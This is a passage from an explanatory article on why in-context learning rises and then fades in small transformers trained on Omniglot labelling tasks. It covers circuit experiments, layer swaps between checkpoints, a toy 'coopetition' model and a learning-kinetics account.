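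Each layer had eight heads, and the residual stream had 64 dimensions, so each head had eight dimensions. The researchers made 12,800 classes by rotating and flipping Omniglot characters, with 20 drawings per class. Each training sequence consisted of two drawings, their labels and a query drawing, for a total of five tokens. Only one of the labelled drawings belonged to the query's class. As in the earlier experiments, each class kept a fixed label. A fixed image network turned the drawings into vectors before they reached the transformer.

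On the ICL, label-available and flipped-label tests, the researchers compared only the outputs for the two context labels, so guessing gives 50%.

### From one strategy to the other

The induction heads in layer 2 formed early in training, and ICL then became the dominant strategy. When the context labels conflicted with the trained ones, the model mostly followed the context. But it was also developing context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which uses stored associations to choose between the labels in the context.

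Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the model had both strategies, and the balance shifted from ICL to CIWL. Accuracy on the flipped-label test fell to 50%, when the two were equally strong, and later to zero, when the model always gave the trained label. By the end of the run, ICL had disappeared and the model answered 98.7% of the label-available sequences correctly.

With 32 sequences per step, the period of coexistence ran from about step 94,000 to step 625,000. The 12-layer models of 2023 reached their ICL peak only after step 500,000, so the small model lost the ability much sooner and after far fewer repetitions. By step 625,000, or 20 million sequences, each class had been the query about 1,560 times, compared with about a million times in a full 2023 run.

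The researchers repeated the run with several random seeds. Changing the order of the data made almost no difference, and changing the initial weights shifted the timing but not the general course of training. They studied individual heads in one main run, so the number of heads that perform a particular function may differ in other runs.

### What took the place of ICL

The model barely learned to answer without help from the context. When Singh and colleagues extended the main run to 16 times its original length, accuracy on the IWL test reached only 0.08%. That is about ten times better than guessing, but the researchers couldn't rule out noise.

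This figure can't fairly be compared with the 98.7%, because choosing among 12,800 labels is much harder than choosing between two. The researchers therefore also scored the label-available test against all 12,800 labels. The model still did far better on it than on the IWL test, so having the right label in the context helped.

The researchers did find a trace of pure memory. When they removed all 16 attention heads, no information could travel from the context to the query, and the query's vector went straight to the output. The network still ranked the right label above the wrong one in 62.5% of the label-available sequences. But when they kept the heads and removed the direct path instead, accuracy fell by only two points, to 96.7%, so the network relied almost entirely on the heads.

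The heads responsible were in layer 2, and they acted as skip-trigram copiers. A skip-trigram is a pattern of three tokens that needn't be next to each other, in this case

… label … query → label.

Suppose class X had label 24 in training. When the query is a drawing of X, a skip-trigram copier attends to 24 wherever it appears in the context and copies it to the output, regardless of which drawing comes before the label. If 24 isn't in the context, the head has nothing to copy, so a model with this strategy fails the IWL test.

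At the end of training, all eight heads in layer 2 each gave, on average, roughly 80% of their attention to the right label, whether that label belonged to the first drawing or the second.

Attention alone doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, because later computation may not use what the head copies. To test this, the researchers used clamping, which means holding part of a network's activity at chosen values. They switched off every layer 2 head but one, then fixed how that head divided its attention between the two context labels. Across 5,000 sequences, the model's answers followed this division almost perfectly, with the model producing the right label more often when the head gave it more attention. The result was the same for each head. This is strong evidence that the heads copy whatever label they attend to, but it doesn't show how they find the right one.

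### What layer 2 needs from layer 1

A skip-trigram copier needs only one layer, because a single head can learn that drawings of X should attend to the token 24. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by training a one-layer model on the same data. It learned CIWL just as well as the two-layer model and, as expected, never developed ICL.

Yet the two-layer model depended heavily on layer 1 even when it was using CIWL. To find out how, the researchers separately examined the query and key vectors, which determine where a layer 2 head attends, and the value vectors, which hold what it copies from each position.

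They first ran the model normally and recorded these vectors. Then they removed the output of layer 1 and ran the model again, restoring all the recorded vectors except one kind. The drop in accuracy shows how much that kind of vector depends on layer 1. They also tested whether layer 1 affects the output without going through layer 2.

| Contribution of layer 1 that they removed | Accuracy on the label-available test |
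|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Direct contribution to the output | 98.5% |
| Contribution to layer 2's query vectors | 95.4% |
| Contribution to layer 2's value vectors | 59.3% |
| Contribution to layer 2's key vectors | 57.5% |

Since guessing gives 50% accuracy, removing layer 1's contribution to either the values or the keys eliminated more than four-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing its contribution to the queries had little effect, presumably because the final drawing already contains what the head has to match.

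An induction circuit has similar requirements. Its previous-token head passes information to the induction head, through the keys, about which drawing came before each label. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues had trained a similar two-layer network on a task that only ICL could solve. Three of its layer 1 heads attended to the previous token. In his thesis, Singh reports that removing those three heads' influence on where layer 2 attended cut accuracy from almost 100% to 70%, while removing their influence on the values made almost no difference. The other five layer 1 heads mattered mainly for the values, and removing that contribution cut accuracy to 34%.

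So ICL in the 2024 network and CIWL in the 2025 one both relied on layer 1 for keys and values. The CIWL model didn't have to work this way, as the one-layer model shows. The researchers therefore suspected that CIWL was reusing parts of the circuit that had carried out ICL.

### Exchanging layers between checkpoints

They tested this with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. They split each checkpoint into a front half, containing the embeddings (the vectors that represent the labels and positions in the sequence) and layer 1, and a back half, containing layer 2 and the final step that turns the residual stream into logits. They then joined halves from different checkpoints to see which half had to change for ICL to fade.

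In one experiment, researchers combined layer 1 from each training checkpoint with layer 2 from the end of training, when the model had stopped using in-context learning (ICL). If ICL had faded because layer 2 changed, all of these combined models should have been bad at ICL.

The combined models were good at ICL when their front halves came from the period when ICL was strong, and they used CIWL when their front halves came from later in training. Their scores on all the tests closely followed those of the original run, except in the flat stretch at the very start of training, before the induction heads had formed. A layer 2 that had ended up serving CIWL could therefore still carry out ICL when it received input from an earlier layer 1.

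The other experiment kept the front half fixed. The researchers combined the front half of one checkpoint with the back half of each later checkpoint, and the test scores hardly changed. If the front half came from a time when ICL dominated, ICL continued to dominate even with a layer 2 from much later in the run. They repeated this from several starting checkpoints, and the scores stayed flat each time. In slides presenting the work, Singh and colleagues called the dynamics of layer 1 the crucial piece.

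Either result alone would be weaker evidence. Holding the back half fixed shows that the decline doesn't require any change in layer 2 after its early formation, and the test with the front half fixed shows that the changes in layer 2 weren't enough to produce the decline.

Both halves came from the same training run, which matters because layer 2 has to read from the part of the residual stream where layer 1 writes, and networks with different initial weights end up using different parts. In his work on the 2024 network, Singh found that layer 2 learned much faster when he supplied a trained layer 1 that had started from the same initial weights as the rest of the network. Halves from unrelated runs might fail to work together even if each worked properly in its own network.

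The experiments don't show what would happen if layer 1 were frozen during training. In the combined models, layer 2 had developed alongside a layer 1 that kept changing, and the models weren't trained further after the layers were swapped. If layer 1 had been frozen, layer 2 might eventually have learned another way to use stored associations. Singh accepts that comparing checkpoints can be misleading about what causes learning, but argues that it is good enough for identifying what each layer does in an ordinary run.

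The front half also includes the embeddings, so the exchange alone can't distinguish changes in the layer 1 heads from changes in how the model represents labels or positions. The evidence for changes in the heads comes from their attention.

### From the previous drawing to the label itself

In the main run, nearly all the attention of the layer 1 heads at a label's position went to the label itself or to the drawing just before it. While ICL was strong, several heads attended to the drawing, as previous-token heads do. As CIWL took over, their attention moved to the label itself. Singh and colleagues saw much the same patterns on the training sequences and the various tests, so the change wasn't specific to one kind of input.

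The layer 2 heads kept working, but attended to different labels. On flipped-label sequences, they at first attended to the label next to the matching drawing, as induction heads should. Later, the same heads attended to the other label, which the query's class had in training.

The researchers suggested a possible explanation for both changes. They believe that a layer 1 head attending to a label learns to turn it into a prototype, a vector that represents a typical drawing of the class with that label. Layer 2 can then work as before, comparing the query with the information at each label's position and copying the label that matches best. That information comes from the drawing in the context early in training, and later from a prototype stored in the weights.

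The table applies this explanation to four of the example sequences used earlier to compare the tests. The query is again a drawing of X, and the trained labels are 24 for X, 25 for Y and 12 for Q.

| Context | Early: information from layer 1 | Early answer | Late: information from layer 1 | Late answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25 (training) | X at 24, Y at 25 | 24 | typical X at 24, typical Y at 25 | 24 |
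| X 0, Y 1 (ICL test) | X at 0, Y at 1 | 0 | typical drawings of two unrelated classes | a guess |
| P 24, Q 12 (label-available test) | P at 24, Q at 12 | a guess | typical X at 24, typical Q at 12 | 24 |
| X 25, Y 24 (flipped-label test) | X at 25, Y at 24 | 25 | typical Y at 25, typical X at 24 | 24 |

The early and late answers differ on every sequence except the training one, and they match the rise and fall of the test scores.

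This explanation also fits the exchange experiments. The final layer 2 worked with an early front half that supplied information about real drawings, and with a late one that supplied something else. This requires the two kinds of input to be similar enough for layer 2 to use either, as a drawing of X and a prototype of X would be.

But the evidence for prototypes is indirect, because it shows that the late input serves the same function as a drawing without showing what that input contains. Singh and colleagues explained that the idea is hard to check directly, partly because a network can represent a prototype along any set of directions in the residual stream, as long as layer 2 reads from the same ones. The evidence that layer 1 switched from the drawing to the label is much stronger than the evidence about what it then wrote to the residual stream.

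The switch also narrows the competition suggested by the 2023 experiments to the attention weights of individual heads. At any position, a head's weights add up to one, so putting more weight on the label leaves less for the drawing before it. The eight heads can divide the two jobs between them, which may be how ICL and CIWL coexisted for so long.

### Thousands of associations in eight heads

CIWL requires the model to link 12,800 classes to their labels, but layer 2 has only eight heads with eight dimensions each, too few for each link to have its own head or even its own dimension. Singh and colleagues suspected that the heads store the links in superposition, meaning that the links' representations overlap so that the heads can store more links than they have dimensions.

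One reason was that the heads looked alike on average but differed on individual sequences. For a given query, one head might attend strongly to the right label while another attended to the wrong one.

The researchers also tried to improve the layer 2 heads, each of which gave only about 80% of its attention to the right label. They sharpened a head's attention by lowering the softmax temperature, which controls how evenly the attention weights are spread. This made the model more accurate when that head was the only one active in layer 2, but often made the model worse when all eight were active.

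The result suggests that the heads balance one another, and that a head's partial attention to the wrong label is useful when the other heads are active. If the heads' contributions simply added together, improving one head should usually help the whole network. In the 2024 network, the contributions were largely separate and did add together. That network had to handle only 50 classes with one drawing each, so it had much less to fit into the same number of heads.

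The researchers called their evidence for superposition preliminary. The experiments show that the heads interact, but not how the network arranges the 12,800 links. The overlap also makes the prototype explanation harder to check, because any single link is harder to isolate.

### Which heads ICL depends on

Head 1 in layer 1 attended to the previous token for part of the run and then stopped. Singh and colleagues found from the attention patterns that heads 4 and 7 contributed to the same job, so the loss of head 1 alone did not explain the loss of ICL. When they removed all three heads at once from checkpoints between about 3 million and 15 million sequences, around the peak of ICL, accuracy on the ICL test dropped to chance.

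They then retrained the model from the same initial weights, with the three heads disabled from the first step. ICL still appeared, slightly later than usual, and then faded a little more slowly. This shows that ICL can develop without these heads, presumably because the remaining heads learned to supply the information about previous drawings instead.

ICL needed heads 1, 4 and 7 at its peak, but none of the three was essential for it to develop. Removing heads from a checkpoint shows what the model depends on at that moment, when the rest of the network has already developed with them and has no chance to adjust. Disabling them from the start of training shows whether the model can learn the same ability without them.

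ICL did require previous-token attention, though. In another run, the researchers stopped every layer 1 head from attending to the previous token throughout training. ICL never appeared, while CIWL developed on much the same schedule as usual. In this model, then, ICL depends on some layer 1 heads attending to the previous token, but different heads can learn to do this. Its decline is better described as layer 1 switching from one function to another than as the loss of a particular head.

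The opposite mistake is also possible, because a head can be useful even if removing it does no harm. In 2024, Singh and colleagues removed the eight heads in layer 2 of their network one at a time. Removing any of seven heads barely changed accuracy, and removing the strongest, head 3, lowered it by only a percentage point or two. Someone relying on this test might conclude that most of the heads did nothing.

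With all the heads but one switched off, several that had seemed unimportant did well. Head 3 alone reached about 98%, roughly matching the other seven together. According to Singh, heads 1 and 2 each reached more than 75% alone, in a task with five possible labels. The heads were redundant, so the network could lose almost any one of them and still perform well.

The researchers also trained that network with only one layer 2 head active from the start. Whichever head they kept, the network eventually solved the task, though it took longer than with all eight. The connections between the layers were also redundant, since each previous-token head could support at least one of the strongest induction heads, and some supported several.

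These 2024 results come from data that only ICL could solve, so they don't concern transience directly, but they show why it would be risky to explain the decline by watching one head or removing heads one at a time. The exchange experiments in the 2025 model avoid this problem because they replace a whole layer, including all its backup heads.

### Changing the position embeddings and adding MLP layers

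A previous-token head needs information about position to find the token just before the current one. The main 2025 model used learned absolute positional embeddings, which give each position in the sequence its own vector and adjust it during training. Singh and colleagues also tried sinusoidal embeddings, which give each position a fixed vector based on sine waves, and rotary embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors according to their positions. With either of these, the two-layer attention-only model never developed ICL on this task.

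The researchers suspected that these schemes make previous-token heads harder to learn. But the 12-layer models of 2022 and 2023 developed ICL with sinusoidal embeddings, so learned embeddings aren't necessary in larger networks. The two-layer network of 2024 formed induction heads with rotary embeddings, so those don't rule out the circuit either. Its data could be solved only by ICL, whereas the 2025 data also allowed CIWL. CIWL may take over before a slow previous-token head can form, but the runs don't test this.

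When the researchers added MLP layers to the two-layer model, ICL rose and fell in much the same way on the main dataset. But in the run with five drawings per class, ICL came back after fading, so they limited their circuit analysis to models without MLPs.

MLP layers also made pure IWL, the model's ability to remember without help from the context, much stronger on a dataset with few classes and few drawings per class. The near absence of pure IWL in the main model may therefore be partly due to its architecture, as well as to training data that always included the right label.

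This makes it uncertain how much of the circuit applies to the 12-layer models in which the researchers first saw the effect. Those models kept ICL better when the penalty was applied to their MLP layers than when it was applied to their attention layers, so they may have stored their associations largely in the MLPs. If so, a change in what one attention layer passes to the next would be only part of the reason they lost ICL.

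## Why the fading strategy appears at all, and how it was made to last

The switch in layer 1 explains how the two-layer transformer lost in-context learning (ICL), but not why it learned ICL. It ended up with context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which even a one-layer model can learn without developing ICL. In 2025, Singh and colleagues argued that ICL appears because CIWL is already forming. Both strategies use the same layer 2, so progress towards one is partly progress towards the other.

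### Two explanations that didn't hold up

A two-layer model does not seem to need ICL to reach CIWL. When the researchers blocked previous-token attention in layer 1, ICL never appeared, but CIWL still formed on much the same schedule as usual.

The result also suggests that the competition between ICL and CIWL is lopsided, with ICL doing little to hold CIWL back. The absence of ICL made only a small difference to how soon CIWL formed.

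Later experiments gave evidence against another possible explanation, which Singh and colleagues raised in 2023, that parts of the randomly initialised network happened to suit ICL. ICL still appeared when they retrained the small model with three important previous-token heads disabled, and it rose and fell in much the same way from other initial weights.

### Learning stalls when only ICL works

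The researchers then made ICL-only data by giving the classes random new labels in every sequence. The label next to the matching drawing was still the right answer, but there were no fixed associations to store, so CIWL was useless.

ICL did not form faster on data where it had no competing strategy. The loss got stuck at about 0.69, the level for a model that splits its probability evenly between the two context labels. On the usual data, where CIWL also works, ICL was already strong after about 3 million sequences.

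Plateaus like this can occur when several parts of a circuit have to work together. Suppose an answer depends on the product of three numbers, a, b and c, and training has to bring each of them up to 1. The loss is (1 − abc)², and its slope with respect to a is

−2bc(1 − abc).

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, the slope for each is about −0.02, so all three barely move. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the slope for a is −1.8, which is 90 times as steep. Each part therefore learns slowly until the others are in place.

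Singh and colleagues had found this pattern in a real network in 2024. They divided the induction circuit into three parts: the previous-token step in layer 1, the matching step in layer 2, and the step that copies the label to the output. When the network had to learn all three, its loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly. When the researchers supplied perfect matching throughout training, so the network only had to learn to copy, the loss fell smoothly from the start.

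That network had only 50 classes and left the plateau on its own within a million sequences. Adding classes lengthened the plateau because matching became harder to learn, so a much longer plateau with 12,800 classes is unsurprising.

### Borrowing layer 2 from a CIWL model

If CIWL builds the parts of layer 2 that ICL needs, using layer 2 from a CIWL model should end the stall. Singh and colleagues took layer 2 and the output step from the end of the ordinary run, when the model had switched to CIWL. They froze these weights and trained the rest of the network on ICL-only data. This time, ICL emerged quickly.

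But the model that supplied layer 2 had used ICL earlier in its training, and its layer 2 might have been useful only because of that. The researchers therefore trained another model on CIWL-only data, in which every sequence had the form of the label-available test, so ICL was never useful during training. They then repeated the transfer with layer 2 weights from different stages of this run.

Weights from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into the run allowed ICL to emerge, but earlier and later weights didn't. Early on, layer 2 presumably hadn't learned enough to be useful. The researchers suggested that it later became too specialised in CIWL.

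This is the best evidence for cooperation, because layer 2 could support ICL without having taken part in it before. It also affects how to interpret the easier experiment, because long training on CIWL alone made layer 2 unsuitable for ICL, while layer 2 from the ordinary run was still suitable at the end. Either its earlier role in ICL or the mixed demands of the ordinary data may have kept it more flexible.

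In the ordinary run, though, ICL was strong after 3 million sequences, while layer 2 from the CIWL-only run didn't help until almost 10 million. The transfers therefore show that CIWL can prepare layer 2 for ICL, but not that it does so early enough to explain the ordinary run. Layer 2 may develop sooner on the ordinary data because both strategies help to train it.

A failed transfer is also hard to interpret, because a borrowed layer 2 may perform the right function and still be hard to combine with a new layer 1. This could explain some of the late failures, since longer training may have made layer 2 less compatible with a new layer 1.

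### When CIWL forms first

The researchers also took whole models from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the ordinary data, with no weights held fixed. Models taken early in the run developed ICL and then lost it, as usual. Models taken later kept using CIWL and never developed ICL. This supports their explanation that ICL fails to emerge on data with few classes and few drawings per class because CIWL forms too quickly.

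Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived a formula for a similar effect. They studied a two-layer transformer with one head per layer that had to complete a pair of tokens, either by finding the pair earlier in the context or by recalling it from memory. Once the model has memorised the usual pairs, the gradient that trains ICL shrinks to a fraction

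f_r + (1 − f_r) × f_v

of its previous size. Here f_r is the share of queries about rare tokens, which the model can't memorise because they never recur. The other quantity, f_v, is how often a common token has an unusual partner. Memory fails in just these cases, so only they still provide a reason to learn ICL. If 10% of queries are rare and 10% of the others have an unusual partner, ICL keeps 19% of its gradient. The formula is an approximation that improves as the vocabulary grows and the model becomes more confident in its memory.

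In the image-labelling data, every class recurs and always has the same label, so both quantities are zero. By this formula, a model that had memorised the labels would have almost no gradient left for learning ICL, which fits the results from the models in which CIWL had already formed.

But the model of Musat and colleagues used pure memory rather than CIWL, and memory formed before ICL. This may be partly because they treated all the memorised pairs as interchangeable, so training could strengthen every association at once by increasing a single number. The image-labelling model had to link 12,800 varied classes to their labels, which may have given ICL time to form first.

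### Useful, on the way and fast

Singh and colleagues concluded that ICL emerges before CIWL takes over if it meets three conditions:

- It is useful, because it reduces the loss on the training data.
- It is on the way, because a network that is learning CIWL passes close to an ICL solution.
- It is fast, because it can form before CIWL is complete.

The relationship between ICL and CIWL is called "strategy coopetition", after a game theory term for rivals that also cooperate. Early Hollywood studios, for example, competed for talent and audiences but worked together on industry standards. ICL and CIWL cooperate by sharing layer 2 and compete over what layer 1 attends to.

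In slides presenting the work, Singh and colleagues also described a "backwards hysteresis", in which later strategies affect the development of earlier ones. This is possible because CIWL, which becomes dominant later, begins to form while ICL is still developing.

Musat and colleagues found a similar mixture of cooperation and competition between induction circuits. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, the previous-token head and the induction head can be in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The two circuits that begin in layer 1 cooperate because they share a previous-token head. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it uses those layers differently. Which circuit won depended on the initial weights, sometimes including weights outside the winning circuit.

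Sharing layer 2 can't explain the transience that *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reported in a one-layer transformer.

### A toy model of the two strategies

To find out whether these ingredients are enough to make a strategy rise and fall, Singh and colleagues built a much simpler learning problem. It has no images or attention heads, only four vectors, which gradient descent adjusts to minimise

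(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

The starred vectors are the targets. The symbol ⊗ means every product of one entry from each vector, and ‖…‖² means the sum of the squares of the entries. The expression inside the first pair of ‖ signs is the error of the ICL mechanism, and the expression inside the second is the error of the CIWL mechanism.

| Symbol | What it stands for | Size or value |
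|---|---|---|
| a | The layer 1 part of ICL | 20 numbers |
| b and c | The layer 2 parts that both strategies use | 20 numbers each |
| d | The layer 1 part of CIWL | 160 numbers |
| μ₁ | The long-run disadvantage of ICL | 0.1 or 0 |
| α | The strength of competition in layer 1 | 0.1 |

The formula multiplies the two errors because either strategy can solve the training task, so reducing either error lowers the loss. Both errors contain b and c because the transformer's two strategies share layer 2. When training improves b and c for one strategy, it usually improves them for the other. The last term represents competition between the strategies. It is zero only when a or d is zero, so it penalizes keeping both strategies.

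The researchers made *d* longer than *a* so that CIWL would be slower to learn. In their simulations, they adjusted each squared error for the number of products it contained. Each number in *a* affects 1/20 of the products in the ICL error, while each number in *d* affects only 1/160 of those in the CIWL error. All else equal, each number in *d* therefore gets a gradient one-eighth as large. In the transformer, CIWL is plausibly slower because it has to store thousands of associations.

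The next table shows the formula's values once b and c have reached their targets. For simplicity, it scales each error to 1 when the mechanism is absent and ‖a⊗d‖² to 1 when both are complete.

| What the model has learned | ICL error | CIWL error | Loss if μ₁ = 0.1 | Loss if μ₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| ICL only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| CIWL only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
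| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With μ₁ and α both at 0.1, the simulation starts on a plateau because a, b, c and d all depend on one another. ICL forms first and is almost complete after about 5,000 iterations. This removes most of the loss, but some remains because of μ₁, and the model can remove it only by learning CIWL.

The factor that multiplies the CIWL error has now fallen from 1.1 to 0.1 on the scale in the table, so the pressure to learn CIWL is much weaker and d improves slowly. As d improves, there is less to gain from ICL, and the competition term pushes a towards zero. Eventually ICL disappears and CIWL remains.

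The researchers ran this simulation from 12 random starting points. The timing varied, but the pattern was mostly the same. Some runs were still on the plateau when the simulation ended.

The toy model also showed a brief rise in CIWL error just as ICL was nearing completion. The researchers hadn't noticed this in the transformer, but when they went back to its loss on the label-available test, they found a similar bump. They suspected that competition from ICL was temporarily setting CIWL back, but said they didn't fully understand it.

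When they set μ₁ to zero and ran another 12 simulations, ICL formed first and stayed. ICL could now reduce the loss to zero by itself, so learning CIWL could not lower it further, and the competition term drove d to zero.

The formula also accounts for the models in which CIWL formed too early for ICL to appear. It multiplies the ICL error by the CIWL error, so once the CIWL error is zero, learning ICL brings no benefit.

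The run without previous-token attention is harder to reconcile with the toy model. If ICL greatly weakens the pressure to learn CIWL, preventing ICL should make CIWL form sooner, but in the transformer it made little difference. This might be because *b* and *c* also lose the early training they get from ICL, which would slow CIWL and cancel out the speedup. Running the toy model with *a* fixed at zero would test this.

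### Making the context drawing identical to the query

The simulations suggested that ICL would last if it were both faster than CIWL and just as good in the long run. It was already faster on the usual data, so the researchers looked for a change to the data that would remove its long-run disadvantage.

CIWL matches the query to a label, which is the same token every time, while ICL matches it to another drawing of the same character, which may look quite different. The researchers therefore made the matching context drawing identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings across the dataset, so this change did not reduce the variation CIWL had to handle.

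ICL now persisted in the two-layer model. Accuracy on the flipped-label test approached 100% and stayed there, so the model consistently followed the context even when the context conflicted with the labels it had learned in training.

The researchers then tried the same change in the 12-layer model from 2023, putting three copies of the query among the eight context drawings. ICL showed no sign of declining by the end of the run. But this model changes much more slowly, and even with ordinary drawings it hadn't fully lost ICL by then, so this result is weaker evidence that ICL would last indefinitely.

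Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, also found that exact copies help ICL. They trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture on sequences of images and labels, 10% of which had no example of the query's class in the context. On Omniglot, exact copies made ICL stronger and less transient, and a single copy was enough for it to emerge. On three datasets of more complex images, bursty sequences produced ICL only when they included exact copies.

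They suggested instead that exact copies help by making matching easy. The previous-token head is little use without matching, so easier matching lets it start to help sooner. Consistent with this, they saw previous-token heads form in the model trained with copies but not in the one trained without them.

This explains why ICL emerges more easily, but not necessarily why it lasts. It also means the 2025 experiment may have made ICL faster as well as more accurate. In the toy model, extra speed alone wouldn't make ICL permanent, because CIWL would still have the lower loss whenever μ₁ was above zero. But in a run of limited length, a strategy that declines very slowly can look permanent.

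Another way to favour ICL is to make memory less reliable. Bratulić and colleagues gave the query's class the wrong label in 20% of sequences. When those sequences were bursty, they also changed its context labels to match, so the context still predicted the target label when the memorised one was wrong. The model then developed strong ICL even with only 200 classes, where ICL hadn't appeared before. If the formula from Musat and colleagues applies here, ICL would keep about a fifth of its gradient after the model had memorised the usual labels. However, the experiment didn't test whether ICL would last.

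The two changes also worked together on recordings of brain activity, where guessing gives about 33% accuracy. Accuracy on three new datasets stayed between 33% and 34% with bursty sequences alone, but rose to between 38% and 48% with label changes and exact copies.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that repetition always made models learn their training data faster, but that too much of it led to strategies that didn't generalise well. A model that has seen only exact copies might learn to recognise identical images without learning to match different drawings of the same character. This doesn't seem to have happened in Bratulić and colleagues' experiments, where models could still use context to label images from classes they hadn't seen in training.

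*Contrast Matters* (2026), a study of training on language tasks, found that a context also needs contrast. Without it, a model may copy labels without identifying the relevant example. The image-labelling experiments avoided this problem because each context included at least one drawing from another class with a different label.

### How much the toy model explains

ICL lasted in the experiment with identical drawings. This supports the imperfect-match hypothesis from 2023, that models turn to memory because matching drawings in the context is never quite reliable. The 2023 results on variation within a class also support it, since ICL declined more steeply when each class had more drawings, although there were only two runs per setting.

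But the researchers didn't measure how much lower the loss from CIWL was than the loss from ICL, so they have no direct estimate of the advantage that μ₁ represents. Identical drawings probably also sharpen attention, since an exact match should get a higher score than an approximate one. This makes it hard to say how much of the original decline came from variation between drawings and how much came from attention spread over the wrong ones.

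A stricter test would make the context drawings gradually less similar to the query. If imperfect matching causes the decline, ICL should fade sooner as the differences grow, at least when it forms at a similar time.

The toy model shows that shared parts, different speeds, competition and a small long-run advantage are enough to produce transience. It can't show that they cause transience in a transformer, because the researchers built all four into the formula. The value of μ₁ alone ensures that CIWL has the lowest possible loss. Evidence that layer 2 serves both strategies has to come from the transfer experiments, and evidence for competition from the changes in layer 1.

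The model is more convincing where it led to something new, such as the bump in the CIWL loss and the idea of using identical drawings. But neither clearly tests cooperation. Even if the two strategies shared nothing, you would still expect the faster one to last once it became as good as the slower one. The two sets of simulations differed only in μ₁, so they don't show how much sharing b and c matters. Giving each mechanism its own versions of b and c could show this.

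Musat and colleagues relied less on choosing by hand which parts of the model to keep. They proved that, under certain assumptions, if their two-layer model starts within a certain 28-dimensional space, it stays there throughout training. In their experiments, most of the learning took place along four directions, three for ICL and one for memory. Training restricted to those four closely matched ordinary training, which is stronger evidence that a simplified model has kept the important parts. But their data included queries that memory couldn't answer, so ICL was always useful. The analysis therefore doesn't explain why a model would lose ICL when memory can answer every query.

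## Two mathematical accounts: speed of memorising and accuracy of prediction

The toy model of strategy coopetition loses in-context learning (ICL) because its formula gives the rival strategy a lower final loss. Two studies from 2024 try to explain the loss of ICL without assuming in advance which strategy wins. The first focuses on speed, since memorising takes time and whichever strategy forms first removes most of the training signal that would improve the other. The second focuses on accuracy and proposes that a model comes to rely on whichever strategy makes fewer errors on a given input.

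### Attention for context, an MLP for memory

The account based on speed comes from Nguyen and Reddy's *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They used a simpler task than image labelling, in which each of K random vectors had a permanent label, +1 or −1. Each training sequence contained N of these labelled vectors, usually 100, followed by a query that was an exact copy of one of them. The model could label the query by finding the matching vector in the sequence and reading its label, or by memorising the labels of all K vectors. K is the task diversity of the training data.

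Each item shared a token with its label, so the network didn't need a previous-token head to connect the two. One attention layer followed by an MLP was enough. With 100 pairs in the context, the network memorised when K was well below about 10,000 and used ICL when K was well above it, with a sharp transition between the two.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy replaced the network with a "minimal model" that adds two logits together:

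total logit = MLP's logit + attention's logit.

A positive total favours the label +1 and a negative one favours −1. The MLP sees only the query, so all it can do is memorise. Attention contributes

w × (average of the context labels, weighted by attention).

Two numbers describe everything the attention part learns. The first, β, sets how sharply attention picks out the copy of the query. The second, w, sets how much the label it finds counts towards the answer. If different items have nothing in common, the copy's share of the attention is

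e^β / (e^β + N − 1).

With 100 items in the context, this share is 1% when β is 0, 60% when β is 5 and 99.6% when β is 10. The model learns in context when β and w are both large.

Nguyen and Reddy assumed that the two parts work independently and that two numbers are enough to describe the attention layer. They didn't derive either assumption from the transformer, so the case for the minimal model depends on whether its predictions hold in the real network.

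### How each part slows the other

In a task with two labels, the slope of the loss with respect to the total logit has the same size as the probability the model gives to the wrong label. Both parts contribute to this total, so that probability scales the learning of both. When it falls from 50% to 1%, the training signal to each part shrinks to a fiftieth, regardless of which part improved the predictions.

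The two strategies therefore compete even though they share no weights. The 2023 proposal was that ICL and memory interfere because they need room in the same residual stream. In the minimal model, each can hinder the other even with unlimited room, because it leaves the other less loss to remove.

At first, the competition runs in only one direction. Attention contributes almost nothing until ICL forms, so the MLP memorises at full speed. Near the start of training, the attention part changes at the rates

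change in w = (c₁/N) × (e^β − c₂w)

change in β = (c₁/N) × we^β.

Here c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone would give to the wrong label. It starts at one half and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. The other quantity, c₂, also depends on the MLP and lies between 0 and 1.

Both rates are slow at first because they are divided by N. Growth in one number speeds up growth in the other, as in the earlier example of a circuit with several parts, so a long plateau ends in a sudden jump in ICL. Memorising lengthens the plateau by reducing c₁. If the MLP has cut c₁ from 0.5 to 0.05, ICL develops at a tenth of its original speed, and if c₁ reaches zero before the jump, ICL never forms.

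Once ICL has formed, it slows memorisation. Suppose w has reached 5, attention always finds the copy, and the MLP has memorised nothing. The model then gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.7% instead of 50%, so the MLP learns about 75 times more slowly than at the start. But it still learns, and this slow progress later threatens ICL.

### A race that depends on the number of pairs

If the MLP could never memorise anything, the time ICL takes to form would be roughly

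t = N × √(2π) × e^(−β₀),

up to a constant factor, where β₀ is the value of β at the start of training. This formula is for small β₀ and an initial w of zero.

When the MLP does memorise, one can think of 2c₁ as the speed of a clock. The clock runs at normal speed before the MLP has learned anything, slows down as the MLP learns, and stops when the MLP has memorised every pair. ICL forms only if the clock reaches t before it stops.

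Nguyen and Reddy couldn't calculate how long ICL has to form, so they measured it by training MLPs, without attention or context, to memorise between 500 and 50,000 pairs. The total time was finite and grew roughly as K^0.7, where K is the number of pairs. Ten times as many pairs therefore gives ICL about five times as long to form.

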